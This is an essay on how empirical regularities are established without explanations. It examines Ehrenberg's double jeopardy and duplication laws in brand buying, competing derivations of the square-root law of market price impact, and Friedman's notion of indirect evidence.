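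Ehrenberg considered a result well established only if it recurred in many sets of data that differed in known ways. A single set was not enough, however large, because the pattern might depend on something peculiar to it. Mill would have confined the patterns to the times and places observed, and Ehrenberg's response was to observe more times and places. The 1988 edition reports that the data by then covered more than thirty kinds of product, from aviation fuel to toilet paper, in Britain, continental Europe, the United States and Japan, between 1950 and 1985, over periods from a week to a year.

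### Double jeopardy and the duplication of purchase

In 1963 the sociologist William McPhee noticed that unpopular things are at a double disadvantage, because fewer people choose them and those who do also like them less. Ehrenberg found the same "double jeopardy" among brands. A small brand has fewer buyers than a large one, and they buy it slightly less often. *A Systematic Investigation of the Estimation of the Dirichlet Model* (Kearns, 1999) reprints figures for American laundry detergents in 1985. That year 54 percent of households bought Tide, and those households bought it 4.4 times on average. Only 9 percent bought Solo, and they bought it 2.4 times on average.

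The small brand need not be worse. In *Double Jeopardy Revisited* (1990), Ehrenberg, Goodhardt and Barwise asked readers to imagine two equally good restaurants, one known to 80 percent of a town and the other to 20 percent, where knowing one doesn't make a person more or less likely to know the other. Most people who know the first don't know the second, so 90 percent of them name the first as their favourite. Most people who know the second also know the first and split evenly between them, so only 60 percent of those who know the second name it as their favourite.

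Ehrenberg's other main pattern, the duplication of purchase law, concerns the customers that brands share. The proportion of a brand's buyers who also buy brand X depends on how many households buy X, and hardly at all on which brand they started from:

share of brand Y's buyers who also buy X = *D* × share of all households that buy X

with roughly the same *D* for every pair of brands in the market. If *D* is 1.2 and 30 percent of households buy X, about 36 percent of any other brand's buyers will also buy X. As The Marketing Society's *Does empirical science have a place in marketing?* points out, this means that brands do not have separate groups of customers, which many marketers find hard to believe.

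Double jeopardy also has a simple formula. Let *b* be the share of households that buy a brand in some period, and *w* the average number of purchases per buyer. Then, for all the brands in a market,

*w* × (1 − *b*) = a constant, approximately

If the constant is 3, buyers of a brand that reaches 40 percent of households should buy it 5.0 times on average, and buyers of a brand that reaches 10 percent should buy it 3.3 times. The larger brand sells six times as much, mainly because it has four times as many buyers.

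Gerald Goodhardt and Christopher Chatfield, who worked with Ehrenberg, derived this formula from two assumptions. One is that buying one brand is independent of buying another, which is the duplication law with *D* equal to 1. The other is that every brand's customers buy the product category, meaning all brands together, equally often. Take three brands, A, B and C. Someone who buys A does so *w*A times, has a chance *b*B of also buying B, and has a chance *b*C of also buying C. The average buyer of A therefore buys the category this many times:

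*w*A + *b*B*w*B + *b*C*w*C

For the average buyer of B, the number is

*w*B + *b*A*w*A + *b*C*w*C

The second assumption makes these equal. The terms for C cancel, which leaves *w*A(1 − *b*A) = *w*B(1 − *b*B).

The proof is short and correct, but both of its premises are regularities in the purchase records. It connects double jeopardy to two other observed patterns but doesn't explain any of them by what shoppers want or know. Users can still use the proof to tell when to distrust the formula. If *D* is well below 1, for example, the same algebra gives *w*(1 − *Db*), and purchases per buyer should differ less between large and small brands.

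### How well the formula fits

For the 14 detergents in Kearns's table, *w*(1 − *b*) averages about 2.3. Here is what that average implies for five of them, along with the predictions of a more elaborate model, the Dirichlet:

| Brand | Households buying | Purchases per buyer | Formula | Dirichlet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tide | 54% | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Wisk | 29% | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Cheer | 19% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
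| Solo | 9% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Rinso | 6% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

*Double Jeopardy – 50 years on* reports 32 replications covering more than 500 brands. One group repeated an American study of instant coffee with British and Danish data from about three decades later, and households still bought a typical brand about three times a year. Another compared ten grocery categories in 1998 and 2014, before and after online shopping became common. Others covered chocolate in Egypt (including households living on less than two dollars a day), nappies in Russia, and about 9,000 airliners sold to over 800 customers between 2005 and 2015. Double jeopardy appeared every time, and the formula's errors for groceries averaged no more than about half a purchase a year.

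That is an impressive range, but some of the criteria were easy to meet. A good fit required an average error below 0.9 purchases and below 20 percent, a correlation above 0.6 between predicted and observed rates, and a visible difference between large and small brands. Guessing 2.8 purchases for every detergent in Kearns's table would ignore double jeopardy but be wrong by only 0.3 purchases on average, or 11 percent, because most brands have similar rates. The correlation is a harder test, but it can depend heavily on one large brand. The correlation for the Dirichlet model's predictions of purchases per detergent buyer is 0.95, but it drops to about 0.7 without Tide.

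Premium ice cream and tea bags failed the correlation test badly. Supermarkets' own brands make up more than half of sales in both categories. Because only one chain stocks each of these brands, each has few buyers, but those buyers purchase it often. *Double Jeopardy – 50 years on* nonetheless concludes that no boundary conditions were found. A fairer conclusion would be that the direction of the law holds very generally and its size only roughly, which does not make the law precise within one kind of market.

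### What the Dirichlet model assumes

The Dirichlet model predicts both laws and several other patterns from an imaginary population of households. Its assumptions are as follows:

1. Each household buys the category at random times around a steady average rate. If it buys coffee five times a year, its chance of doing so in any given week is about one in ten, regardless of when it last bought some.
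2. The average rates differ between households and follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can describe a population with many light buyers and a few heavy ones.
3. Each household has a fixed probability of choosing each brand, say 60, 30 and 10 percent, and every purchase is a fresh throw of this loaded die.
4. The dice differ between households and follow a Dirichlet distribution, which leaves no room for special affinities between particular brands. A number called *S* measures how alike the dice are. If *S* is small, most households buy mainly one brand, and if it is large, they all spread their purchases in much the same way.
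5. How often a household buys the category has no bearing on which brands it prefers.

An analyst supplies the size of the category, the brands' market shares and estimates of how much households differ. The model then gives the number of people who buy each brand, how many purchases they make on average, how many will buy it again, and how many buy no other brand in the category.

The Dirichlet model is formally a derivation, since it yields double jeopardy and duplication without assuming them. But researchers built it to fit patterns they already knew. *The Dirichlet* (Goodhardt, Ehrenberg and Chatfield, 2006; a reprint of their 1984 paper) presents the model as integrating "already well-established empirical regularities". In 1972 Ehrenberg admitted that there was no strong reason for the gamma assumption except that the model worked, though Goodhardt and Chatfield found such a reason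 within months.

Some of the assumptions are also plainly false. One is that purchases occur at random times, which would mean that a household that bought coffee this morning is as likely as ever to buy more this afternoon. In a 1973 study described by Kearns, Chatfield and Goodhardt tried a version with more regular timing, and it predicted almost the same distribution of purchases, so the good fit gives hardly any reason to prefer one account of timing to the other. Ehrenberg conceded that a good fit was not necessarily a rigorous test of the assumptions. He wrote that the theory of repeat-buying seemed to be "conceptually wrong" because it broke down over very short periods, but he kept it because it worked over longer ones.

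The model is therefore mainly a very compact summary of the separate laws. It adds that they should fail if the market is not steady or if some group of brands compete mostly among themselves.

Sharp and Driesener (2000), in *The Dirichlet's Buyer Behaviour Assumptions Really Do Matter*, knew of no published case in which the Dirichlet model had failed, and worried that it might fit anything. They therefore applied it to a market where they expected it to fail, 15 colleagues' choices of where to have lunch over 39 days. Some colleagues avoided eating the same thing two days running, some went out in groups, and a few were devoted to one deli. The model predicted that 73 percent would use the deli at least once, but only 40 percent did. Across all the options, the predicted share of users was wrong by 12 percentage points on average, compared with about one point in ordinary markets.

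This shows that the model can fail, and in roughly the ways one would expect from its assumptions. It is a weak measure of severity, because each colleague counts for almost 7 points, so the average error amounts to fewer than two people. The failure also required large and obvious violations of the assumptions. Smaller violations might go unnoticed in a panel of thousands.

### Bemmaor's criticism

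The French marketing scholar Albert Bemmaor (1994) argued in *Commentary on ASC Ehrenberg's “Theory or Well-Based Results”* that the estimates of the model's parameters were not reproducible. He also argued that the model did not capture double jeopardy adequately, because brands differ in how many shops stock them.

Limited distribution can make a brand deviate from the formula. Suppose that the constant in a market is 3, and that a brand is on sale only in shops used by a quarter of households. Among those households it does as well as a large brand, reaching 40 percent of them and selling to each buyer 5 times. Nationally it reaches only 10 percent of households, so the formula predicts 3.3 purchases per buyer instead of 5. Supermarkets' own brands also sell more per buyer than the formula predicts.

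Ehrenberg replied in the same volume that each successful prediction of the model also tested its assumptions about individual buyers. That is true, but it does not answer the complaint about distribution, because a prediction can succeed when the assumption behind it is false. Ehrenberg and Sharp (2000), in *Managerial Uses of Descriptive Marketing Models*, later mentioned patchy distribution as an example of a deviation that is usually small or unsurprising. This is a reasonable answer for a manager who knows which brands have patchy distribution, but a less satisfactory defence of the model, which contains nothing about shops.

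Ehrenberg largely agreed with the critics about the parameters. Kearns reports that Ehrenberg listed the instability of *S* as a problem for further work, since its value differed between periods and even between samples from the same market. The shape of the pattern therefore recurs from market to market, but the analyst has to measure its size each time. Engel's law similarly holds in direction almost everywhere, though the size of the effect varies.

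Kearns lists other known errors. The model underestimates how often completely loyal customers buy. It also overestimates repeat buying over long periods, by about 15 percent over a year in a study of nine product categories by Robert East and Kathy Hammond. This suggests that buyers' purchase probabilities slowly change. Bongers and Hofmeyr, in *Why Modeling Averages Is not Good Enough*, attacked double jeopardy on similar grounds, using records of individual panel members whose habits appeared to shift. The Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *A short critique of “a critique of Double Jeopardy”* answered that the model's fixed probabilities are a benchmark for measuring change.

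Even if Bongers and Hofmeyr are right about individuals, double jeopardy may still hold. *Double Jeopardy – 50 years on* followed British shampoo buyers for six years, long enough for many of them to change their habits, and the formula still predicted purchases per buyer to within about a quarter of a purchase on average. Contrary to what Koopmans expected, an observed law can evidently be more reliable than the assumptions used to derive it, because other assumptions may lead to the same result.

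### Conditions that the replications did not vary

Replication under varied conditions answers much of Mill's worry well. Double jeopardy has held in Denmark, in 2014 and among airlines, so it does not depend on British shopping habits, the absence of the internet or the low price of soap. Each replication rules out a collocation that the law might have depended on, and researchers can do this without identifying the one it does depend on.

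Repetition under varied conditions cannot rule out a condition that all the replications share. The Phillips curve also held in several countries and over many decades, nearly all of them with low expected inflation. Ehrenberg's markets differ much more from one another, but most were close to steady, which by his rule of thumb meant that average purchases changed by no more than about 10 percent from one period to the next. Most buyers in these markets also knew the brands already and could choose among close substitutes. Good results in the growing markets of Egypt and Russia weaken the suspicion that the law needs a steady market, though they come from only three of the 32 replications.

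Another difficulty is that analysts can redefine the market. When brands don't share customers as predicted, Ehrenberg's followers usually look for a partition in the market, such as the one between leaded and unleaded petrol. The Marketing Society describes the general policy as keeping the rule and looking for a specific reason for the exception. This is sensible if the reason can be checked separately, but otherwise no counterexample could refute the law.

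Aircraft purchases are a good test of the duplication law. In *Teaching Marketing Science*, Bennett tabulates which airlines bought from which manufacturers between 2009 and 2019. Under the law, about 25 percent of every other manufacturer's customers should also have bought from Airbus. The actual figures range from 14 percent for De Havilland Canada to 37 percent for Boeing. Bennett explains the irregularities by aircraft size, since Airbus and Boeing make large planes and the others mostly make smaller ones. Anyone can check seat counts, so the explanation is not arbitrary. But it does not cover Bombardier, which makes small planes even though 34 percent of its customers also bought from Airbus.

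Replications can also differ in ways that make them hard to compare. Tyson (2024), in *Sign congruence, external validity, and replication*, shows formally that replication does not in general teach researchers whether a finding carries over to new settings, and can mislead them if they pay too little attention to the design of each study. Replications in Ehrenberg's tradition are easier to compare than most because they use similar panels and the same few measures everywhere. But the Russian nappy data in *Double Jeopardy – 50 years on* covered only households that buy nappies, while the British data covered all households. If half of all households buy nappies, a brand bought by 20 percent of households is bought by 40 percent of nappy buyers. At four purchases per buyer, *w*(1 − *b*) is 3.2 when calculated for all households and 2.4 when calculated for nappy buyers. The formula may fit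 within each country, but the Russian and British constants cannot be compared.

### From forecasts to advice

The laws are most useful for judging what is normal. Suppose a brand in the market with a constant of 3 reaches 10 percent of households and averages 3.3 purchases per buyer. Its managers may worry that their customers are disloyal, but they can see from the formula that this rate is usual for a brand of that size. If the brand doubles its sales, they should expect nearly all of the growth to come from new buyers, with the brand reaching about 18 percent of households and purchases per buyer rising only to 3.7.

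Ehrenberg's successors often go further and tell managers how to grow their firms. The Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *The Double Jeopardy Law in B2B shows the way to grow* concludes that a firm cannot grow sustainably by concentrating on loyalty alone. Bennett teaches that a loyalty programme meant to make existing customers buy more often goes against the usual pattern of buying and will not work.

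The advice may well be right, but it does not follow from double jeopardy. The law describes what brands of different sizes look like, and so what a brand will probably look like if it grows, but not what made the large brands large. A loyalty programme could raise sales by attracting new buyers, which would leave the brand exactly on the predicted line. Small brands with very frequent buyers are rare, but firms can create them, as supermarkets do with their own brands.

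Following brands as they change gives better evidence than comparing large and small brands at one time. The Marketing Society reports that brands gain share mainly by adding buyers and lose it mainly by losing buyers. This still does not isolate the effect of any one action, because a firm that grows may have improved the product, cut the price and persuaded more shops to stock it in the same year.

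Ehrenberg was more careful about this than some of his followers. He wrote that *Repeat-Buying* did not deal directly with how to change consumers' behaviour, and he left open why one brand sells more than another. When he turned to that kind of question in the 1980s, he relied mainly on experiments. *Generalising a pricing effect* (Ehrenberg and England, 1987) describes a 1986 experiment in Britain that tested whether the response of sales to a given price change would itself generalise. The pricing research did not yield a constant for each brand. *The Ehrenberg Legacy* (Scriven and Goodhardt) summarises it by saying that the response to a price depends on the context, so a manager who wants to predict the effect of a price cut needs evidence about the circumstances in which the firm will make it.

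## When a precise and universal pattern comes before its explanation

Ehrenberg's laws held in direction almost everywhere, but he had to measure their size afresh in each market. Some physicists who study finance claim more for the square-root law of price impact. When an investor buys a lot of a share, the price rises on average in proportion to the square root of the amount bought:

price impact = *Y* × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

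Daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price move, daily volume is the number of shares traded in a day, and *Y* is a number near 1. If *Y* is 1 and volatility is 2 percent, a buy order for 1 percent of daily volume raises the price by about 0.2 percent, and one for 4 percent raises it by about 0.4 percent. Sell orders lower the price in the same way.

Investors usually split such an order into many small "child orders" spread over hours or days. The formula includes the order's total size but not the time taken to execute it. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, consider this at least as puzzling as the square root. An investor whose trades make up 0.1 percent of trading volume while the order is being executed has the same impact as one who buys the same amount ten times as fast.

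Analysts found the square-root law in trading records rather than deriving it from economic theory. In the standard model of how trades move prices, which Albert Kyle published in 1985, an order four times as large has four times the impact. There was still no consensus about the law's cause when Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025) wrote *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*.

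### The Tokyo survey

Public trading records do not show who is trading, so most of the early evidence came from firms that studied their own orders. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used a record of every order for every stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. The exchange's operator gave them the record, which included a code for the server that sent each order, and they used these codes to tell traders apart. Because some traders use several servers, they assigned two servers to the same trader when one had submitted an order and the other had cancelled it.

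They then rebuilt large orders from each trader's runs of trades in one direction. If a trader bought 10, 10, 1 and 5 shares, then sold 3, 2 and 1, and then bought 100, they counted a purchase of 26 shares, a sale of 6 and a purchase of 100. A run could not continue overnight, and they measured impact only for runs that lasted at least a minute. They kept stocks with more than 100,000 runs. The exchange upgraded its trading system in September 2015 and reshuffled the codes, so they treated a stock before and after the upgrade as two cases, which gave 2,299 cases in all.

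For each case they estimated the exponent, the power to which order size is raised to get the impact. A square root has an exponent of 0.5. The average estimate was 0.489, which looks too low for a square root given the standard error of 0.0015. To find out why, they simulated a market where impact followed an exact square root plus noise, keeping the timing of the orders but shuffling their directions. They also repeated the exercise for 1,293 active traders.

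| | Average exponent, real data | Spread (standard deviation) | Average exponent, simulation | Spread, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.489 | 0.071 | 0.489 | 0.062 |
| Traders | 0.493 | 0.177 | 0.521 | 0.167 |

The simulated stocks had the same average estimated exponent as the real ones even though their true exponent was 0.5, so the shortfall seems to come from the estimation method. The estimates also varied almost as much across the simulated stocks as across the real ones, so sampling error alone could explain most of the differences between stocks.

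Sato and Kanazawa took their standard of proof from physics. As a magnet approaches the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, its strength falls according to a power law, and the exponent is the same for materials made of different atoms. Physicists call such an exponent universal because it does not depend on microscopic details. Sato and Kanazawa argued that the exponent of price impact is also the same for every stock and every trading strategy, and they later retitled the paper *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*.

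This is strong evidence that the exponent is close to one half in Tokyo, but weaker evidence that it is exactly one half. The gap between spreads of 0.071 and 0.062 allows for real differences between stocks of about 0.035. The correction that raises the average for stocks from 0.489 to 0.500 lowers the average for traders from 0.493 to 0.472, which is about four standard errors below one half. The average for stocks was 0.518 before the upgrade and 0.469 after it. Some of these discrepancies may come from the simulation, which Sato and Kanazawa call too simple to capture the full dynamics of price impact. They hardly matter for most purposes, because quadrupling an order's size multiplies its impact by 2.05 with an exponent of 0.518 and by 1.92 with an exponent of 0.469.

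The survey resolves part of Mill's worry, since the law evidently does not depend on anything peculiar to Toyota or to one style of trading. But all the cases come from one exchange, and Sato and Kanazawa left out days when the exchange's price limits or trading halts applied and days when a single order used up every offer on the book. The survey is therefore little evidence that the law would hold for a fund that has to sell in a panic. *Y* is not universal either. It averaged 0.84 but differed between stocks, and its average fell from 0.96 before the upgrade to 0.76 after it.

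### The case for an exponent that varies

Earlier estimates of the exponent collected by Sato and Kanazawa range from 0.4 to 0.7. Studies found 0.6 for American shares and 0.5 for Bitcoin. Esteban Moro and colleagues found 0.7 on the Spanish exchange and 0.5 in London, so an order four times as large would have 2.6 times the impact in Spain and twice the impact in London. Many of the differences between estimates may arise because firms studied their own unrepresentative orders, but the Spanish and London figures came from the same researchers and covered various traders. The Tokyo survey cannot rule out a different exponent in Spain.

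Supporters of universality have sometimes applied a loose standard of agreement. Tóth, Eisler and Bouchaud (2016), in *The square-root impact law also holds for option markets*, offered their results as support for a universal mechanism, though Sato and Kanazawa list the exponents as 0.40 to 0.43. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found an exponent of one half for Apple shares, but had to reconstruct the large orders from anonymous records. Correcting for the reconstruction lowers the estimate of *Y* from about 0.7 to about 0.34.

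Theoretical models also gave reasons to expect the exponent to vary. In 2003, Xavier Gabaix and colleagues published a derivation based on how market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell, manage the risk of large orders. In their model, the exponent of price impact depends on how rare very large orders are. If the proportion of orders larger than *Q* falls as *Q* to the power −β, the exponent is β − 1. Doyne Farmer and colleagues obtained a similar formula, α − 1, where α describes how rare very long series of child orders are. Both α and β are typically about 1.5, so both models give an exponent of about 0.5, which is correct for a typical stock.

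Stocks differ in α and β, however, so Sato and Kanazawa could check whether the exponent of price impact varied with either. They found no correlation. Anyone who had refused to accept the square-root law without a derivation could have had one in 2003, but the Tokyo data later contradicted that derivation.

### Hidden orders, arbitrage and inference

Bouchaud and several colleagues developed a theory based on hidden supply and demand. Most people who would sell at a somewhat higher price have not yet placed an order, so their supply is invisible. They assume that this supply is almost zero at the current price, because anyone willing to sell there already has, and that it grows in proportion to the distance above that price. On a graph of supply against price, the supply a buyer must then use up to raise the price by *x* is a triangle with an area proportional to *x*². The price rise is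 therefore proportional to the square root of the amount bought.

This works if the buyer trades so fast that little new supply arrives in the meantime. For slower orders, which make up most of the evidence, the full model predicts that an investor who takes ten times as long over the same order will have only about a third of the impact. Bouchaud and colleagues say that an effect this large would be impossible to miss and that it does not appear in the data. They still favour some version of the theory, but they have not yet reconciled it with slow orders.

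A second group of derivations assumes no arbitrage, meaning that nobody can make a sure or systematic profit from predictable price moves. Jusselin and Rosenbaum (2018), in *No-arbitrage implies power-law market impact and rough volatility*, showed that under this assumption impact has to follow some power law. Muhle-Karbe, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of order flow, market impact, and volatility*, derived the exponent. They assume that prices reflect the buying and selling that traders expect, and that some investors' orders tend to persist in one direction. The exponent of price impact is 2 − 2*H*₀, where *H*₀ measures this persistence and equals 0.5 when there is none.

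From data on 40 stocks, they estimated *H*₀ to be between 0.75 and 0.80, which gives an exponent between 0.5 and 0.4. Their theory also predicts how jaggedly volume and volatility move, with lower numbers meaning more jagged. For volume the prediction is *H*₀ − 0.5, or 0.25 to 0.30, and their estimates range from 0.15 to 0.35. For volatility it is 2*H*₀ − 1.5, or 0 to 0.10, and other researchers have found 0.05 to 0.15. It is impressive that one number roughly accounts for the exponent and both measures of jaggedness.

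But this theory makes a universal exponent of one half look like a coincidence, because a market with more persistent orders should have a lower exponent. Many researchers think that orders persist because investors split them. In the usual model of splitting, 2 − 2*H*₀ equals α − 1, which is Farmer's formula. The Tokyo evidence against Farmer's model therefore counts against this theory too, unless the differences in α between stocks don't produce differences in *H*₀.

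In a third kind of derivation, other traders infer what a large buyer knows. Louis Saddier and Matteo Marsili (2024) imagine a market maker who watches a run of purchases and revises an estimate of the share's true value. The first few purchases change the estimate more than later ones do, and the total change grows with the square root of the amount bought. They assume that the buyer is informed and that the market maker can tell when the order began.

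The Tokyo records allow a test of whether the square-root law depends on information. In *The 'double' square-root law* (2026), Guillaume Maitrier, Grégoire Loeper, Kanazawa and Bouchaud found that the impact of even a single child order grows with the square root of its size, then fades with the inverse square root of the time since the trade. They also shuffled the traders' identities and assembled artificial large orders from unrelated trades. These orders followed the same law, although nobody had planned them or had private information that guided them as a whole.

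Maitrier and his co-authors concluded that impact is essentially mechanical. The test is strong evidence against the idea that prices move because the buyer is right about the share's value. It is weaker evidence against the idea that prices move because other traders infer information from the trades. Those traders in Tokyo could not see who was trading, so they might have reacted to an artificial series as they would to a real one.

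The two square roots do not fully explain the law either. If the impact of each child order fades with the number of child orders the investor places after it, the combined impact of *n* equal child orders is roughly proportional to √*n* times the square root of the size of each, which equals the square root of their total size. But if the impact fades with minutes instead, a slow order has less impact than a fast one of the same size, and the theory has the same problem with speed as the theory of hidden supply.

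### Bonart's derivation and the reply to it

Julius Bonart helped to develop the theory of hidden supply but now thinks it conflicts with a more basic fact. *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) starts from the observation that price changes are very nearly unpredictable. If competition makes them so, they should be unpredictable whether or not one particular investor trades. That investor's impact is the difference between the actual price and what the price would have been if the investor had not traded. If the investor also has no information about where the price is going, successive changes in this difference must be uncorrelated.

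Uncorrelated contributions add up like the steps of a random walk. The variance of the total is proportional to the number of steps, so the total's typical size is proportional to the square root of that number. Four times as many child orders have twice the impact, however fast the investor places them. The derivation is short, avoids the problem with speed and needs no assumptions about hidden supply.

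In October 2026 Bouchaud and colleagues replied that Bonart's argument confuses a typical size with an average. Someone who takes 100 steps, each forward or backward at the toss of a coin, typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, but their average final position is the start. The square-root law describes the average price change, which is upward for purchases. Bouchaud and colleagues describe a model market in which prices are unpredictable and investors uninformed, as Bonart requires, but the impact of a single isolated order is proportional to its size to the power 3/4. An order four times as large then has about 2.8 times the impact.

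This would become a square root only if other traders noticed that a large order had begun and adjusted to it. Bouchaud and colleagues doubt that traders can do this. They calculate that if an order makes up 1 percent of trading and the direction of trades is strongly persistent, traders could not detect it from the pattern of purchases and sales until about a million trades had taken place.

Bonart maintains that the market adapts to an investor's continuing stream of orders and need not detect any single one. The version of the paper dated 27 October 2026 includes a model of such a stream in which the average impact is a fixed fraction of the typical impact, so both follow the square-root law. This answers the objection for investors who trade continually, but it also suggests a test of the theory. Bouchaud and colleagues point out that an order placed weeks after the investor's last one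 may not belong to any such stream, in which case its impact should deviate from the law. All three work at Capital Fund Management, a Paris hedge fund that often trades this way, and its orders do not seem to deviate. They are rechecking the data, so this result is provisional.

The theories also disagree about whether impact depends on the number of orders or the total number of shares. Suppose one investor buys 10,000 shares in 100 orders of 100, and another buys the same number in 25 orders of 400. Bonart expects the first to have twice the impact, because the number of orders matters and their size hardly does. He cites a 2026 study by Tanmaya Lodhia, which found that volume had almost no effect once the number of trades was held constant. If the double square-root law is right, the two investors have about the same impact. These findings are hard to reconcile, and a direct comparison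 on the Tokyo records would be more useful than another derivation.

Bouchaud and colleagues offer an argument of their own, based on adding up volumes. Suppose that *M* equal orders, with independent directions, make up a day's trading. Each is 1/*M* of the volume, so if the exponent is δ, each moves the price by *Y* × volatility × (1/*M*)^δ. Together they account for this share of the day's price variance:

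*Y*² × *M*^(1 − 2δ)

If *Y* and the share of the variance that orders account for are both the same for stocks with 100 orders a day and stocks with 10,000, δ must be one half. This argument is neat and does not require anyone to detect anything. But Bouchaud and colleagues admit they have no underlying reason why the share should stay the same, so the argument replaces one unexplained regularity with another.

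Even the direction of explanation is uncertain. Bonart derives the square-root law from the unpredictability of prices, whereas Sato and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why financial prices exhibit Brownian motion despite predictable order flow*, assume the law and derive random-walk prices from it. Both derivations could be valid, which would show that the two facts are consistent but not which of them, if either, is the cause.

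### Which uses need the right derivation

The square-root law is better supported than any of these theories, partly because a theory that implies the law cannot be more probable than the law itself. If three incompatible theories all imply it, and their probabilities are 30, 20 and 10 percent, the law has a probability of at least 60 percent even without direct evidence. In this case, nearly all the support comes from direct evidence. The theories add little because theorists already knew which exponent they had to obtain.

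Universality also limits what we can learn about the law's cause from the law itself. If the exponent is one half whatever the details of a market, measuring it more precisely will not show which details produce it. The evidence against particular theories came from other findings, such as those on the rarity of large orders, the speed of trading and the effect of shuffling traders' identities.

A fund can estimate the cost of an ordinary order without knowing what causes the pattern. If it buys 1 percent of daily volume in a stock with a volatility of 2 percent and a *Y* of 1, the price ends up 0.2 percent higher. If the impact grows as the square root of the amount bought, the fund pays on average two thirds of that increase, or about 0.13 percent, which is roughly $13,000 on a purchase of $10 million. The fund needs a good estimate of *Y* for that stock, which it can get from past orders.

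The cause of the law matters more if the fund plans to trade in a new way, for example by managing ten times as much money. Bonart warns that the market would adapt, and that the impact law estimated from the fund's earlier trading might become useless. This is Lucas's objection applied to a single investor. But if the square-root law results from a stock of hidden supply, there is less reason to expect the estimate to change.

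An exchange also cannot use the law alone to predict how publishing traders' identities would affect price impact. Publication could change impact a great deal if impact depends on what other traders infer, but perhaps hardly at all if it depends only on volumes. The law alone also does not explain why *Y* fell after Tokyo's 2015 upgrade, which made the trading system about ten times faster. The extra speed may have caused the fall, or something else may have changed in the same years.

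The cause matters most for deciding whether trading makes prices more accurate. *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact*, a Risk.net column, notes that both private information and random noise enter prices through impact. Tóth, Eisler and Bouchaud (2017), in *The short term price impact of trades is universal*, ask whether trades move prices or merely forecast moves that would have happened anyway. The same square-root pattern could appear in the records either way, but a fund that cancels a purchase would prevent a price rise only if trades move prices.

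## What indirect proof can establish

The theories of the square-root law have few successes besides the law itself. A theory that has succeeded widely elsewhere gives much better support to a law derived from it. Before astronomers measure the orbit of a newly discovered moon, they expect it to follow Kepler's laws, because Newton's theory implies that it will and an enormous number of other observations support that theory.

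This kind of proof is indirect because the evidence is about something other than the law. Mathematicians use "indirect proof" to mean a reductio, in which one assumes that a claim is false and derives something impossible. Economists have used a reductio to argue that share prices cannot be predictable, since traders would exploit any pattern and so remove it. A reductio with true premises would prove its conclusion, whereas a wider theory can only make a law more probable.

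### Friedman's indirect evidence

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used an example about trees to explain how a wider theory can support a hypothesis. Suppose someone proposes that leaves grow as if each one wanted as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move anywhere instantly. This correctly implies that leaves in the northern hemisphere are usually denser on the south side of a tree, unless something shades that side. Friedman thought it did not matter that leaves know no physics, because the hypothesis concerns only their density. But he preferred the hypothesis that leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it belongs to a general theory that also applies to many other phenomena. He called the support from those phenomena "indirect evidence" and thought it strengthened the direct evidence from the leaves.

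His reasoning has five steps:

1. A general theory implies the law in question.
2. The theory also implies regularities in other phenomena.
3. People have observed many of those regularities.
4. These observations make the theory more probable.
5. Whatever makes the theory more probable also makes the law more probable.

Friedman is better known for denying that anyone can test a theory by asking whether its assumptions are realistic. According to MacKenzie, in *Theory and Practice*, the economist Paul Samuelson considered this attitude cavalier. But Friedman's essay also describes how assumptions can provide evidence. His example is basing-point pricing, a system in which every seller charges a common base price plus freight from an agreed place, wherever the goods come from. In the early twentieth century, a steel mill in Chicago would charge a Chicago customer the Pittsburgh price plus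 freight from Pittsburgh.

Friedman reasoned that firms that seek profit by any means, including monopoly power, will tend to adopt basing-point pricing if there are few of them, freight is expensive, demand shifts from place to place and open price agreements are illegal. For an economist who wants to predict prices, the desire for monopoly power is an assumption and the pricing system is an implication. A prosecutor reasons from the pricing system to a conspiracy, and looks for letters and memoranda that prove it. If such letters exist, they also support the economist's assumption, even though the economist only wanted to explain prices.

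Friedman admitted that it is hard to say how much confidence indirect evidence adds to a hypothesis. It depends on how closely the phenomena the hypothesis covers are related to those where its assumptions have already succeeded, which people judge from their experience of similar theories. His example was the hypothesis that employers in competitive industries will discriminate by race or religion only if their customers or other workers are prejudiced. Economists have seen the assumption of profit-seeking succeed in many other places, so they tend to find this plausible and accept it on fewer confirming cases. Sociologists are used to theories in which profit matters less, so they are more suspicious.

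Friedman thought the decisive test was whether the hypothesis works for discrimination itself. In a later, related test, Sandra Black and Philip Strahan (2001) found that after American states removed restrictions that had protected banks from competition, men's wages in banking fell by about 12 percent and women's by about 3 percent. This suggests that protected banks had shared their extra profits mainly with men. The evidence concerns sex, not race or religion, but it should influence the sociologist as well as the economist.

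The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's view of assumptions to judging a used car by a road test alone. A road test is excellent evidence of how the car will perform on similar roads. But a buyer who plans to drive it over mountains should also look under the hood, because the condition of the parts helps predict how the car will behave in untested conditions. Koopmans wanted structural equations for much the same reason.

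### Support that does not reach the law

Friedman's reasoning can fail at the last step, because evidence can make a theory more probable without making everything the theory implies more probable. In the simplest case, the theory is two unrelated claims joined together, such as Engel's law and the claim that shares do better in January. Every household survey that confirms Engel's law makes the combination more probable, but gives no information about whether shares do better in January.

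The same evidence can even support a theory and count against a law that the theory implies. Suppose that theory T implies law H. Since H may also be true if T is false, its probability is

P(H) = P(T) + P(not T) × P(H given not T)

If the theory T has a probability of 0.2, and the law H has a probability of 0.5 given that T is false, then P(H) is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. Suppose new evidence raises the probability of T to 0.3 but lowers the probability of H given that T is false from 0.5 to 0.3. P(H) then falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the law has become less probable even though the theory has become more probable.

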